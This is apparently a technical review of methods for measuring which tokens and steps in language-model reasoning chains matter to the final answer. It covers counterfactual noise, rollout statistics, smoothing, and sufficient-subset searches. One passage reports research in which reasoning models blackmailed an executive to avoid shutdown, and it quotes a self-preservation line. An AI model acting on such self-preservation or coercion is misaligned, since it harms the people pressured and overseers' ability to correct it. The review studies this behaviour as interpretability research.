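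This can change PN considerably. Suppose again that "yes" has a probability of 0.6 with the original token and 0.4 with the replacement, but that the replacement always leads the model to write one extra word before it answers. The old and new answers now depend on independent noise, so a run that ended in "yes" has a 60 percent chance of ending in "no" with the replacement. PN rises from 1/3 to 0.6 because of a word that doesn't affect the probability of either answer.

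Reused noise can also favour a token whose meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the model would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely, even though the original choice was cautious. The same could happen in a reasoning chain, where noise that favoured the "7" in "7 × 13" might be applied to a digit of some other number. If the new scene offers an option that the old one lacked, there is no old noise to reuse for it.

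Pona and colleagues propose holding features of the choice's meaning steady instead, such as whether it was cautious. In a test with GPT2-XL, they altered the model to write about women instead of men and compared the biographies it produced. The most likely profession changed in 40 percent of cases with token noise and 4 percent with their method. This difference is unsurprising, because they designed the method to preserve such features. Their method is also suited to a different question, because it does not use the random draws that produced the original text. Its results depend on which features someone counts as the meaning, much as they would depend on the choice of noise.

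### If the outcome is random even given its causes

Pearl's definition of PN assumes that hidden conditions determine how each run would end with or without the cause. The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected that such conditions need not exist, and that counterfactuals have no meaning without them. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Beckers agrees that the conditions need not exist but argues that counterfactuals can still have meaning. His earlier paper, *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), developed an alternative in which the same causes can lead to different outcomes.

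On this view, the actual outcome stays fixed as long as its causes do. If the experimenter imagines a different cause, the outcome is a new random draw. This reasoning underlies Watson and Beckers' formula, in which PN is $P(y'\mid x')$, the chance of missing the target answer with the replacement in place. The formula holds if the causal model includes every cause. In the example, it gives 0.6, the same as with independent draws, and an experimenter can estimate PN from ordinary reruns without a noise model.

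Randomness alone does not remove the ambiguity, however. Watson and Beckers prove that if there may be hidden causes, the range of possible values is as wide as it was under Pearl's assumption. They also replace monotonicity with a weaker condition, stochastic monotonicity: whatever the hidden causes, the token never makes the target answer less likely. Applying their results to the example gives:

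| Assumption | PN |
|---|---|
| None beyond the two measured probabilities | 1/3 to 1 |
| The token never makes "yes" less likely under any hidden condition | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| The token never turns a "yes" into a "no" in any run | 1/3 |
| Outcomes are random and there are no hidden causes | 0.6 |

Pooling runs from different prefixes can easily introduce hidden causes. Suppose half of the runs come from a prefix where "yes" has a probability of 0.9 with the token and 0.7 without it, and the other half come from a prefix where the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4, but applying the formula to each prefix and weighting by the number of "yes" runs gives a PN of 0.45. The researcher therefore has to apply the formula to each prefix separately.

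Beckers gives AI systems as an example of models that can include every cause, since people built them. For a language model, this depends on whether the random number generator counts as part of the system. The generator's state is a value in the computer's memory, and including it makes the outcome deterministic. PN then depends on the sampler again. Leaving the generator out makes sense for someone who wants to understand the model, because two samplers with the same probabilities should not lead to different explanations of what the model wrote. Someone investigating a single run, with the generator's state on file, has good reason to include it.

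Another criticism of *Nondeterministic Causal Models* is that its counterfactuals cannot guide predictions. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) objects that they could make a coin toss look like a good way to settle a country's diplomatic relations if a past toss happened to turn out well. Similarly, under this definition, a run that answered "yes" would still have answered "yes" with its original token in place, even though only 60 percent of new runs do. The definition is therefore unsuitable for forecasting new runs, which is a different task from explaining a past run.

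### What greedy decoding avoids

Greedy decoding has no random draws to hold fixed, so, rounding problems aside, a single edited run shows whether the original run would have ended differently, without a theory of noise.

Comparing only the greedy answers doesn't show how strong an edit's effect is. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.4, the greedy answer changes and the token looks fully necessary. An edit that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 has a larger effect, but the greedy answer stays the same and the token looks irrelevant.

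Greedy decoding also cannot explain most answers that came from sampling. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that decoding greedily after an intervention does not produce the counterfactual version of a text the model has already sampled. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 but sampled "no", a greedy run from the same prefix would write "yes" and so would not reproduce the answer the experimenter wanted to explain.

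## Sampling error and cost

Greedy runs cannot measure how strongly a token affects the answer, and sampled rollouts only estimate it. If 63 of 100 rollouts end in the target answer, another 100 from the same prefix might give 57. More rollouts give a better estimate but take more compute, and a long reasoning chain has thousands of tokens to test.

### Standard errors and sample sizes

Count a rollout as 1 if it ends in the target answer and as 0 if it doesn't. If the target answer has probability $p$, this number has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $S$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $S$. The square root of the result is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically lies from the true probability:

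$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}.$$

With 100 rollouts and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. About 95 percent of estimates lie within two standard errors of the truth, or between 0.4 and 0.6. The standard error is smaller when the true probability is near 0 or 1. At 0.95, for example, it is 0.022.

A necessity test compares two success rates, one with the original token and one with the replacement. The variances of two independent estimates add up, so

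$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{S}}.$$

With 100 rollouts on each side and both rates near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the rates is about 7 percentage points. A true change of 10 percentage points is then only 1.4 standard errors.

By the usual convention, a test reports an effect if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which produces a false alarm in 5 percent of cases where there is no effect. For the measured difference to pass this threshold 80 percent of the time, the true difference $\Delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Setting $\Delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $S$ gives

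$$S=\frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{7.84\times0.5}{0.1^2}\approx 392.$$

Reliably detecting a 10-point change therefore takes nearly 400 rollouts on each side, and a 5-point change takes nearly 1,600. With only 100 on each side, a true 10-point change would be detected about 30 percent of the time. Only measured differences of about 14 points or more would pass the test, so whenever the change was detected, its size would be overestimated.

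### The price of testing every token

The 20 chains in the study by Bogdan and colleagues averaged 4,208 tokens. A rollout from the start of such a chain has to write the whole chain again, while one from near the end writes only a few tokens, so the average rollout is about half a chain long. Sampling 100 rollouts at every token would require the model to write

$$4{,}208\times100\times2{,}104\approx 885\text{ million tokens}.$$

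This would cost about $1,770 for a single chain at $2 per million tokens, the price of GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. With 400 rollouts per token, the total rises to 3.5 billion tokens. Each additional replacement tested at every position adds the same amount. The cost also grows with the square of the chain's length, because a chain twice as long has twice as many positions and its rollouts are twice as long.

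### False alarms

If no token in the chain mattered, testing all 4,208 at the 5 percent level would still produce about 210 apparent effects. If 20 tokens did matter, each with a true effect of 10 points, testing with 100 rollouts on each side would detect about 6 of them, along with about 209 false positives.

A stricter threshold removes most false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole chain below 5 percent. But detecting a 10-point change would then take more than 1,300 rollouts on each side.

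Retesting the flagged tokens with new rollouts takes less compute. The old rollouts can't be reused, because the experimenter picked these tokens for their extreme results in them. A second test at the 5 percent level would leave about 10 of the 209 false alarms. With 400 rollouts on each side, it would use about 360 million more tokens, and it could not recover the 14 important tokens that the first test missed.

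### How much of the curve is noise?

When researchers plot the probability of each answer along a chain, the curves often rise and fall at nearly every token. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues measured how much of this movement is sampling error in *Forking Fast* (2026). They gave 100 multiple-choice exam questions to two models with 8 billion parameters each and sampled 200 rollouts for every plausible next token, at every token for a Llama 3 model and at every sentence for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The dataset took 1.77 billion tokens, only twice the estimate above for one long chain, because they limited rollouts to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model.

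To measure the error, they divided the rollouts from each position into separate groups and compared the groups' answer distributions. Their measure was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|.$$

This distance fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt S$, as the standard error formula predicts. On logarithmic axes, the predicted slope is −0.5. The measured slope was −0.49 for two questions with 1,000 rollouts per plausible token, and between −0.46 and −0.48 for the full dataset.

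With 1,000 rollouts, most of the ups and downs seen with fewer rollouts disappeared, leaving long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sudden changes. Most of the apparent token effects in the rougher curves were therefore noise. This is better evidence that most tokens have no effect than the slope is, because independent rollouts from one position would give the same slope however much the next token mattered.

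Tokens along a smooth curve may still be necessary, since a near-certain token can hardly move the curve even if the answer depends on it.

### Smoothing the curve

The flat stretches make it possible to use fewer rollouts. Suppose ten neighbouring positions have the same true rate of 0.5 and the experimenter samples 20 rollouts at each. The standard error at one position is 0.11, but pooling all 200 rollouts reduces it to 0.035. Pooling across a sudden change from 0.8 to 0.2, however, would give an estimate of about 0.5 on both sides and hide the fork. Bigelow and colleagues' method therefore looks for sudden changes before pooling:

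1. An algorithm called PELT divides the chain into segments. It chooses the breaks that best explain the answer counts, with a penalty for each break so that noise doesn't produce too many.
2. Within each segment, the method pools the answer counts of neighbouring positions, giving more weight to closer ones. It never pools across a break.
3. The method tries different penalties and pooling widths and keeps those that best predict rollouts left out of the fit. With 20 rollouts per position, it fits the curve to 16 and predicts the other 4, and does this five times with a different 4 left out.

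The table shows how many times more rollouts the experimenter would need to get the same accuracy without smoothing.

| Model and positions tested | 5 rollouts | 30 rollouts | 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, every token | 22.1 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama, every fourth token | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek distill, every sentence | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

In a test of Llama at every token, 30 smoothed rollouts were as accurate as about 220 unsmoothed ones, but the advantage had nearly disappeared at 100 rollouts. Bigelow and colleagues estimate the saving at about 15-fold within segments, and about fourfold if accuracy at the forks must stay the same.

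Smoothing does not help at the largest forks, which experimenters most want to find. It helped near forks where the distribution moved by at least 0.10 between neighbouring positions, but not when the threshold was raised to 0.15. At 0.20 it was slightly worse than using the raw counts, although only 21 questions had forks that large. This problem may not show in average accuracy. A version that pooled without first looking for breaks kept 93 to 96 percent of the overall improvement, but in one example with a fork its error was 0.27, compared with 0.009 for the full method.

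The method's error bars are also too narrow. Its 90 percent credible intervals contained the true value only 48 to 64 percent of the time on the questions used to develop the method. Bigelow and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates without the intervals. A smoothed curve can help identify tokens to test, but a claim about one token should rest on new rollouts at that position, without smoothing.

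### Effects spread over many tokens

*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li, 2026) argues for measuring the effects of whole steps instead of single tokens when deciding which steps to reinforce in training. The paper's value $V(h)$ of a prefix $h$ is the prefix's sufficiency for the correct answer. The effect of a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

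Suppose a step has $m$ tokens, and let $h_j$ be the prefix after the first $j$ of them. The effect of token $j$ is $\delta_j=V(h_j)-V(h_{j-1})$. When these effects are added up, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the effect $A$ of the whole step:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\delta_j=V(h_m)-V(h_0)=A.$$

He and Li then use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. It shows that the experimenter can tell whether an effect $\Delta$ is positive or negative, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, if the number of rollouts on each side is at least

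$$N=\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

This bound is conservative. For a 10-point effect and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, it requires 738 rollouts, whereas the standard error formula gives about 190. But both numbers grow in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$, and the rest of the argument depends only on that scaling.

If the effect is spread evenly over the step, each token has an effect of about $A/m$. Detecting it takes $m^2$ times as many rollouts as detecting the effect of the whole step. There are also $m$ times as many tokens as steps to test, so testing every token takes $m^3$ times as many rollouts in total. For example, if a step of 20 tokens raises the success rate by 10 points, each token contributes half a point. By the earlier calculation, detecting that effect takes more than 150,000 rollouts on each side, and testing all 20 tokens takes 8,000 times as many rollouts as testing the step.

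He and Li acknowledge that a step's effect need not be spread across its tokens. If a single token produces the whole effect, it is as easy to detect as the step, and the only disadvantage of testing tokens is that there are more positions to test. Two tokens in a step can also have large opposite effects that cancel, so a test of the whole step finds nothing. The curves in *Forking Fast* contain both slow drifts and sudden changes, so the full penalty probably applies to only some parts of a chain.

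The argument also depends on comparing the success rate before a token with the rate after it, which understates the effect of replacing a likely token. If the model had a 95 percent chance of writing a token that raises the success rate by half a percentage point, replacing that token would lower the rate by 10 points. Nearly 400 rollouts with each token would then be enough to detect the difference.

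He and Li also object to scoring single tokens because the scores depend on how the model words a step. Suppose a model writes "not prime" as two tokens, which raise the success rate by 6 and 4 points. If it writes "composite" as one token instead, that token gets all 10 points, although the meaning is the same. He and Li show that the total for a step does not depend on how it is divided if it starts and ends in the same state. The totals therefore match exactly if the experimenter only groups the same tokens differently. With different wording, the model continues from a different text, so the totals match only if the wording makes no difference to later success.

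Using steps also requires a rule for where each step ends. He and Li asked models to number their steps. A small Qwen3 model did so in 99.6 percent of chains, and a small Gemma 4 model in 75.4 percent.

### Averages are cheaper than single cases

He and Li's main measurement covered 30,000 steps. For each step, they sampled 128 rollouts from each of three prefixes: one ending just before the step, one including it, and one in which a stronger model had replaced it. This took 11.52 million rollouts in total. But the standard error for one step could still be as high as 0.06, about twice the average effect of 0.032 they found in successful chains.

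The average needed far fewer rollouts. With only 500 steps and 2 rollouts per prefix, the estimate was typically within 0.013 of the full result. The standard error for one of those steps could be as high as 0.5, but the errors mostly cancelled out across 500 steps. Sampling 2 rollouts per prefix for 500 steps was more accurate than sampling 4 for 250 steps, with the same total number of rollouts. Finding out whether numbers matter more than connecting words on average therefore takes far fewer rollouts per prefix than finding out whether one particular number mattered in one chain.

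### Cheaper substitutes

The table compares the cost of several methods for a chain of 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences.

| Method | Tokens the model writes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rollouts at every token | 885 million | probability of the answer at every token |
| 100 rollouts at every 16th token | 55 million | the same probability at fewer points |
| 100 rollouts at every sentence | 30 million | the same probability between sentences |
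| one greedy run per token | 9 million | whether one replacement changes one run |
| paraphrase probing | a few reworded questions | how token choices depend on the question's wording |
| rescoring under altered prompts | none | how token probabilities depend on the prompt |

For Critical Token Fine-tuning, Ruan and colleagues use one or two greedy continuations per token, whereas Lin and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts. Processing the positions in parallel made the search more than 25 times faster. But a greedy run produces the same continuation each time, so repeating it cannot correct a misleading yes-or-no result.

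Testing only every $N$th token still gives probabilities but can miss the place where they change. In *Forking Fast*, with 30 rollouts per position, the average error near forks rose from 0.07 when every fourth token was tested to 0.09 for every eighth and 0.16 for every sixteenth. Wider spacing did not increase the error further, because the method was already missing the forks altogether. An experimenter could start with wide spacing and add positions wherever two neighbouring estimates differ, but would still miss a change that reversed between two tested positions.

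Lin and colleagues considered sampling at every token too computationally intensive for large-scale use. They instead trained one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then looked for tokens to which the second model assigned a much higher probability than the first. This method finds tokens typical of incorrect solutions but doesn't test whether they caused a particular wrong answer.

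He and Li forced the model to answer before and after each step and measured the change in the average probability of the correct answer's tokens. This change correlated only weakly with the step's measured effect (0.25 in successful chains and 0.21 in failed ones). This is partly because the measured effects are noisy, but forcing an answer also measures something different from letting the model continue freely.

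### Paraphrase probing

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, look for important tokens by rewording the question. The model first solves the original problem by greedy decoding, then rewrites the question, usually in four ways. The researchers place the original solution after each new version and run the model once on each text to compute the probabilities at every position, without generating a new solution. A token in the original solution becomes a candidate if it is no longer the most probable token at its position. The researchers then select the candidate with the largest gap between its probability and that of the new most probable token.

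In a check using rollouts on 100 wrong solutions by a Llama 3.1 model, the candidates were more likely than random tokens to have rollouts that were almost never correct. Replacing the candidates also corrected more answers than replacing random tokens. The full method tries ten tokens at the chosen position and picks an answer that stays the same across rewordings. With it, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 31 percent to 50 percent using the chosen tokens, but it also rose to 42 percent using random ones. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on finding the right token.

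Paraphrase probing tests whether the question's wording affects a token, not whether the token affects the answer. It can flag a choice between two synonyms and miss a number that the answer depends on but that the model writes under every wording. The rewording can also change the problem. One question in the paper's sample prompt asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. A sample rewording asks for one and a half times as much white, which changes the answer from 3 to 5. Shi and colleagues still need rollouts to test the candidates, and the rollouts account for most of the method's computation.

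### Rescoring the same text

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, kept both the question and the solution unchanged but added a verdict to the prompt. One version told the model that the solution was correct and brilliant, and the other that it was incorrect and terrible. For each token, they measured how much the verdict $c$ changed its log-probability:

$$z_i^{c}=\log P(y_i\mid q,c,y_{<i})-\log P(y_i\mid q,y_{<i}).$$

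The researchers conclude that these changes measure sensitivity to the prompt, not a token's causal contribution to the answer. If the changes showed whether a token helps the model reach the correct answer, the two verdicts should usually push its probability in opposite directions. In 400 solutions by Qwen3 models, 82 to 85 percent of tokens hardly changed in probability under either verdict, and 8 to 10 percent changed noticeably under both. Of this second group, 91 to 96 percent moved in the same direction under both verdicts.

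Large changes were common for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical signs mostly stayed the same. Digits can still be important. After "7 × 13 =", the model will write "91" whatever it has read about the quality of the solution, but a different number there could change the answer. In Ruan and colleagues' replacement tests, most critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B were numbers, which rescoring ranks lowest.

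He and colleagues describe the sensitive words as easy to substitute, but did not replace them and sample new answers. Giving these words slightly less weight in reinforcement learning improved the results. For example, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems was 43.6 percent, compared with 36.7 percent with equal weights. But giving the same words slightly more weight also worked better than equal weights, so the gain is poor evidence that they matter less to the answer.

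## Redundant tokens and smallest sufficient subsets

More rollouts make the estimate for a token more precise, but even a precise estimate can understate how much the model relies on the information in that token. If the same information appears twice in a chain, the model can do without either copy as long as it has the other.

Take the question "Eggs come in boxes with 3 rows of 4. How many eggs are in 35 boxes?" and this invented chain: "Each box holds 12 eggs. With 12 eggs in each of 35 boxes, I need to multiply." The target is the correct answer, 420. An experimenter deletes one or both mentions of "12", keeps the rest of the text and forces an answer. Suppose the model seldom gets the product right without a 12 in the text:

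| First "12" | Second "12" | Forced answers of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 96% |
| deleted | kept | 95% |
| kept | deleted | 95% |
| deleted | deleted | 20% |

Deleting either mention of "12" lowers the rate by 1 percentage point, so both would seem unnecessary if we tested one token at a time. Deleting both lowers it by 76 points. This is the same overdetermination as with the two marksmen. Testing pairs of tokens would reveal the effect here, but would miss it if there were a third mention. Testing larger groups takes many more tests, since a chain of 144 steps has 10,296 pairs of steps and 487,344 groups of three.

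The model can also rewrite the missing content. If the experimenter deletes both mentions and lets the model continue freely, it may multiply 3 by 4 again and still answer 420. Nikankin and colleagues note that changing a single token or step often has no measurable effect, so they delete whole sets of steps.

### Resampling until the content stays away

The resilience score of a sentence in *Thought Branches* is the number of times its content comes back before it stays absent:

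1. The researchers cut the chain just before the sentence and let the model write the rest again.
2. A program finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the score goes up by one. The researchers cut the text just before that new sentence and resample from there.
4. They stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

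If an idea returns five sentences later, returns again after the next cut and then disappears, its score is 2.

The researchers applied this to the blackmail scenario, using four reasoning models and 20 chains per model that ended in blackmail. They sorted the sentences into six kinds, including those that assess the situation, identify leverage over the executive, make a plan or express a wish to survive. When they resampled each sentence once, all six kinds had roughly similar importance. They then counted only rollouts in which the sentence's content never returned. By this measure, planning sentences were noticeably more important, while self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", had negligible importance, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a fall in the blackmail rate from 50 to 46 percent gives a divergence of about 0.003.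 Self-preservation content was also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling.

The paper suggests that self-preservation sentences justify the decision to blackmail but do not cause it. However, the prompt still contains the emails announcing the shutdown and an instruction for the model to consider what its situation means for its goals. These sentences may therefore have little effect because they repeat a motive that the model can get from the prompt. The researchers don't regard the result as definitive evidence about self-preservation.

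Planning scores high partly because of how the measure is defined. One of the planning sentences proposes an email threatening to expose the executive's affair. A rollout that never contains anything similar can hardly end in blackmail, because blackmail consists of making such a threat. This is like removing every sentence that gives the answer to a mathematics problem and then finding that the answer has changed.

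### Recovery from damaged steps

Models can also recover when an experimenter damages a step instead of removing it. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved. They edited each chain at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length, cut off the rest and sampled eight continuations. There were seven kinds of edit:

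- a correct step by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain on an unrelated topic

A model counted as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations were correct. Recovery was close to perfect in most cases, but weaker after early edits and for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters). Results were similar on science and logic problems. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of the models' own reasoning between those steps.

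Most edits sharply increased the share of sentences expressing doubt, which is about 15 percent in unedited chains. The share returned to normal within about five sentences. For example, when the researchers inserted a passage on slavery and the US Constitution into a chain about a two-digit number, the model wrote "Wait, hold on", wrote that its problem was about a number, and went back to solving it.

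The exception was paraphrasing, which kept the content but removed many expressions of doubt. The model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 8 percent of sentences. Although the paraphrase introduced no errors, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. This suggests that doubt helps models recover, but a direct test found a more limited benefit. Adding "Wait" after early edits to logic chains raised recovery from an unrelated opening by 20.5 percentage points, but raised recovery from the other six edits by about 3 points or less.

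A model can write much more reasoning and still reach the same answer. After the Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, QwQ-32B's chains were 167 percent longer than the originals, not counting the inserted text. Comparing lengths can therefore reveal a repair that comparing answers would miss. This doesn't work for every model, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before even when the inserted step was correct.

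von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's damaged chain from the 30 percent mark. QwQ-32B recovered in 97 to 99 percent of cases, whichever of three models had written the beginning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 65 to 67 percent, even when QwQ-32B had written the beginning. Recovery thus depended almost entirely on the model that continued. Since every model had already solved these problems, a strong one could probably have solved most of them again from the prompt alone.

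### Deleting one step and keeping the rest

An experimenter can prevent such repairs by deleting a step, keeping the others and forcing an answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* does this for every step of a sample of correct chains and calls a step critical if deleting it makes the answer wrong. Only 80 of 8,507 steps were critical on MATH-500, and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K. The share of critical steps ranged from 0 to 8.9 percent across the four models and two benchmarks.

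The paper concludes that more than 90 percent of steps are individually dispensable, but this doesn't imply that 90 percent of the steps could be deleted together. In the egg example, either mention of "12" can be removed, but not both.

The test keeps the end of the chain, which usually gives the answer, so it measures only a step's direct effect. In a separate test on 120 correct MATH-500 chains per model, the last 5 percent of a QwQ-32B chain was always enough for a correct forced answer.

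The paper also does not explain well why its results vary across models and datasets. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for 62 of the 80 critical steps on MATH-500, although it wrote fewer than a tenth of the steps tested there, and it had none on GSM8K. The paper argues that each step matters less in a longer chain, which would explain why the other three models had lower rates of critical steps on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. But DeepSeek-R1's chains are also longer on MATH-500, and its rate was higher there.

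### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

Deleting one step at a time misses redundancy, so researchers also look for a small set of steps that is sufficient without the others. Testing every subset would find the smallest one that leads to the target answer, but a chain of $p$ steps has $2^p$ subsets. For 50 steps that is about $10^{15}$, which would take about 36,000 years at a thousand tests per second.

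Greedy removal is much faster. The experimenter deletes a step, checks whether the remaining steps are still sufficient, and restores the step if they are not. She continues until she cannot delete any remaining step. For 50 steps, this takes at most 1,275 tests, even if she restarts the list after every successful deletion.

The result can depend on the order of deletion. Suppose a chain about the eggs contains these three steps:

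- A: "12 × 35 = 420."
- B: "12 × 30 = 360."
- C: "12 × 5 = 60."

Suppose also that the model can answer from step A alone, or from steps B and C together, but not from B or C alone. If the experimenter deletes A first, she can then delete neither B nor C and ends with two steps. If she deletes B first, she can delete C as well and ends with A alone. The pair B and C is minimal, because neither step can be deleted, but it is not the smallest sufficient subset.

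Greedy removal can also miss a smaller sufficient subset when two steps must be removed together. Suppose one step contains a number that is too high by 10, and a later step subtracts 10. Deleting either step alone would make the answer wrong by 10, so a search that removes one step at a time would keep both, even though deleting both would leave the answer intact.

### Pruning tokens by likelihood

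Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, apply greedy removal to single tokens. They start from a chain with a correct answer and use the model's probabilities instead of sampled answers:

1. For each remaining token, they compute a score for the text without it.
2. They permanently delete the token whose removal leaves the highest score.
3. They compute all the scores again for the shorter text, and repeat until the chain reaches a chosen length.

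The order of deletion ranks the tokens, with the least important first. Singh and Hakkani-Tür compare two scores. If $q$ is the question, $r_K$ the tokens still in the chain and $a$ the answer, they are

$$L_{\text{answer}}=\log P(a\mid q,r_K),\qquad L_{\text{joint}}=\log P(r_K\mid q)+\log P(a\mid q,r_K).$$

Only the answer score measures sufficiency. The joint score also rewards text to which the model assigns high probability, and this can outweigh the effect on the answer. Suppose that deleting a hard-to-predict number from the chain raises the log-probability of the rest of the chain by 3 and lowers that of the answer by 2. The joint score rises by 1, although the probability of the answer may have fallen from 0.90 to 0.12. The main experiments use the joint score. Singh and Hakkani-Tür do not present their rankings as causal explanations of what the model computes.

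In 1,000 GSM8K reasoning chains, numbers and mathematical symbols were removed last, while pronouns and similar references were removed early. The pattern was the same but weaker with the answer score, so part of the preference for symbols may come from requiring the remaining text to be easy to predict.

The ranking changed as the text became shorter, so a ranking computed from the full chain predicted later deletions less well than one updated along the way. Redundancy would produce this effect, because the second "12" becomes important once the first is deleted. Changes in how predictable the text is could also contribute.

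To test whether the surviving tokens were useful, Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker models on the shortened chains. These models were more accurate than models trained on chains of the same length produced by four other methods, including random deletion and TokenSkip, which uses importance labels derived from GPT-4. Training on tokens selected by the joint score also worked better than training on tokens selected by the answer score. As with Critical Token Fine-tuning, these gains show that the selected text is good training material, but they don't show that the answer depended on it.

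The method requires a lot of computation. Shortening a 250-token chain by 30 percent requires scoring 15,975 versions of the text, and shortening 8,000 GSM8K chains by this much took 20 hours on eight H100 processors. A small network given only the attention each token received predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.88, so it may be a faster substitute.

### Core subsets

Nikankin and colleagues search for sufficient subsets of reasoning steps, where each step is a sentence. They use five reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and HARP. To test a subset, they add the opening of an answer after it, which forces the model to answer. They count the subset as sufficient if at least four of five sampled answers are correct.

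This condition alone would accept the sentence "The answer is 420", which the model could simply copy. A subset must therefore also be attainable, meaning that the model could plausibly have written it in response to the question. They measure this with perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If $r$ is the full chain, $r_K$ the subset and $d$ an immediate statement of the correct answer, then

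$$\text{attainability}(r_K)=1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(r_K\mid q)-\mathrm{PPL}(r\mid q)}{\mathrm{PPL}(d\mid q)-\mathrm{PPL}(r\mid q)}.$$

The full chain scores 1 and the immediate answer scores 0. If their perplexities are 1.5 and 11.5, a subset with a perplexity of 3 scores 0.85, which passes the threshold of 0.8. Thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 gave subsets of nearly the same size, and only a threshold of 0.99 made them larger.

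Before the search, the researchers exclude problems that the model can solve without reasoning. They keep a problem only if the model gets at least four of five answers wrong when forced to answer from the question alone.

They also delete every step that states the answer or is sufficient by itself. Depending on the model and benchmark, only 33 to 71 percent of the chains that had passed the earlier filters were still sufficient after this deletion, and the study excludes the rest. The chains it covers are probably more redundant than average, because their other steps are enough to support the answer.

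Next, they keep only the shortest sufficient prefix, which averaged 34 to 64 percent of the steps in the chain. They then greedily remove steps from this prefix and call what remains the core.

The researchers compare three ways of deciding what to remove first. The first uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in the model's internal representation of one step would affect the probabilities of later steps. The second uses an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third uses a random order. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the sufficient prefix.

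| Benchmark | Model | Gradients | Random | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| | R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 |
| | R1-Distill-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 |
| | R1-Distill-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS-20B | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| | R1-Distill-1.5B | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| | R1-Distill-7B | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
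| | R1-Distill-14B | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

With gradients, the core was 18 to 31 percent of the prefix, or roughly 7 to 19 percent of the original chain. Gradients gave smaller cores than a random order in nine of the ten comparisons, but by only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The random order did better for OLMo on HARP, contrary to the paper's claim that gradients consistently give the smallest cores.

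The small margin is understandable, because every method keeps a deletion only if the remaining steps pass the same tests. These tests largely determine which steps remain, while the ranking mainly affects the order in which deletions are tried. The small cores are therefore good evidence that much of the text can be removed, but only weak evidence that gradients identify the important steps.

The outside judge did worse than a random order in all ten comparisons. It may have favored a derivation that a reader could follow, while the model could answer from fragments. The cores found with gradients include sentences such as "Let's compute vectors", which contributes no result.

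Sampling noise probably makes the cores too small. A subset with a true success rate of 60 percent still has a 34 percent chance of getting at least four correct answers out of five. The search runs this test for each attempted deletion and can retry a failed deletion after removing other steps, so lucky passes accumulate. A random order starts with every step as a candidate, so it makes more attempts, which may have narrowed the gap between it and gradients. Testing each finished core with a hundred new forced answers would show how many cores are sufficient.

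### More than one explanation

A chain can have several minimal sufficient subsets, and these may have no steps in common. A search that returns only one of them may therefore miss other explanations of the answer. In the example with steps A, B and C, A is one explanation, and B and C together are another.

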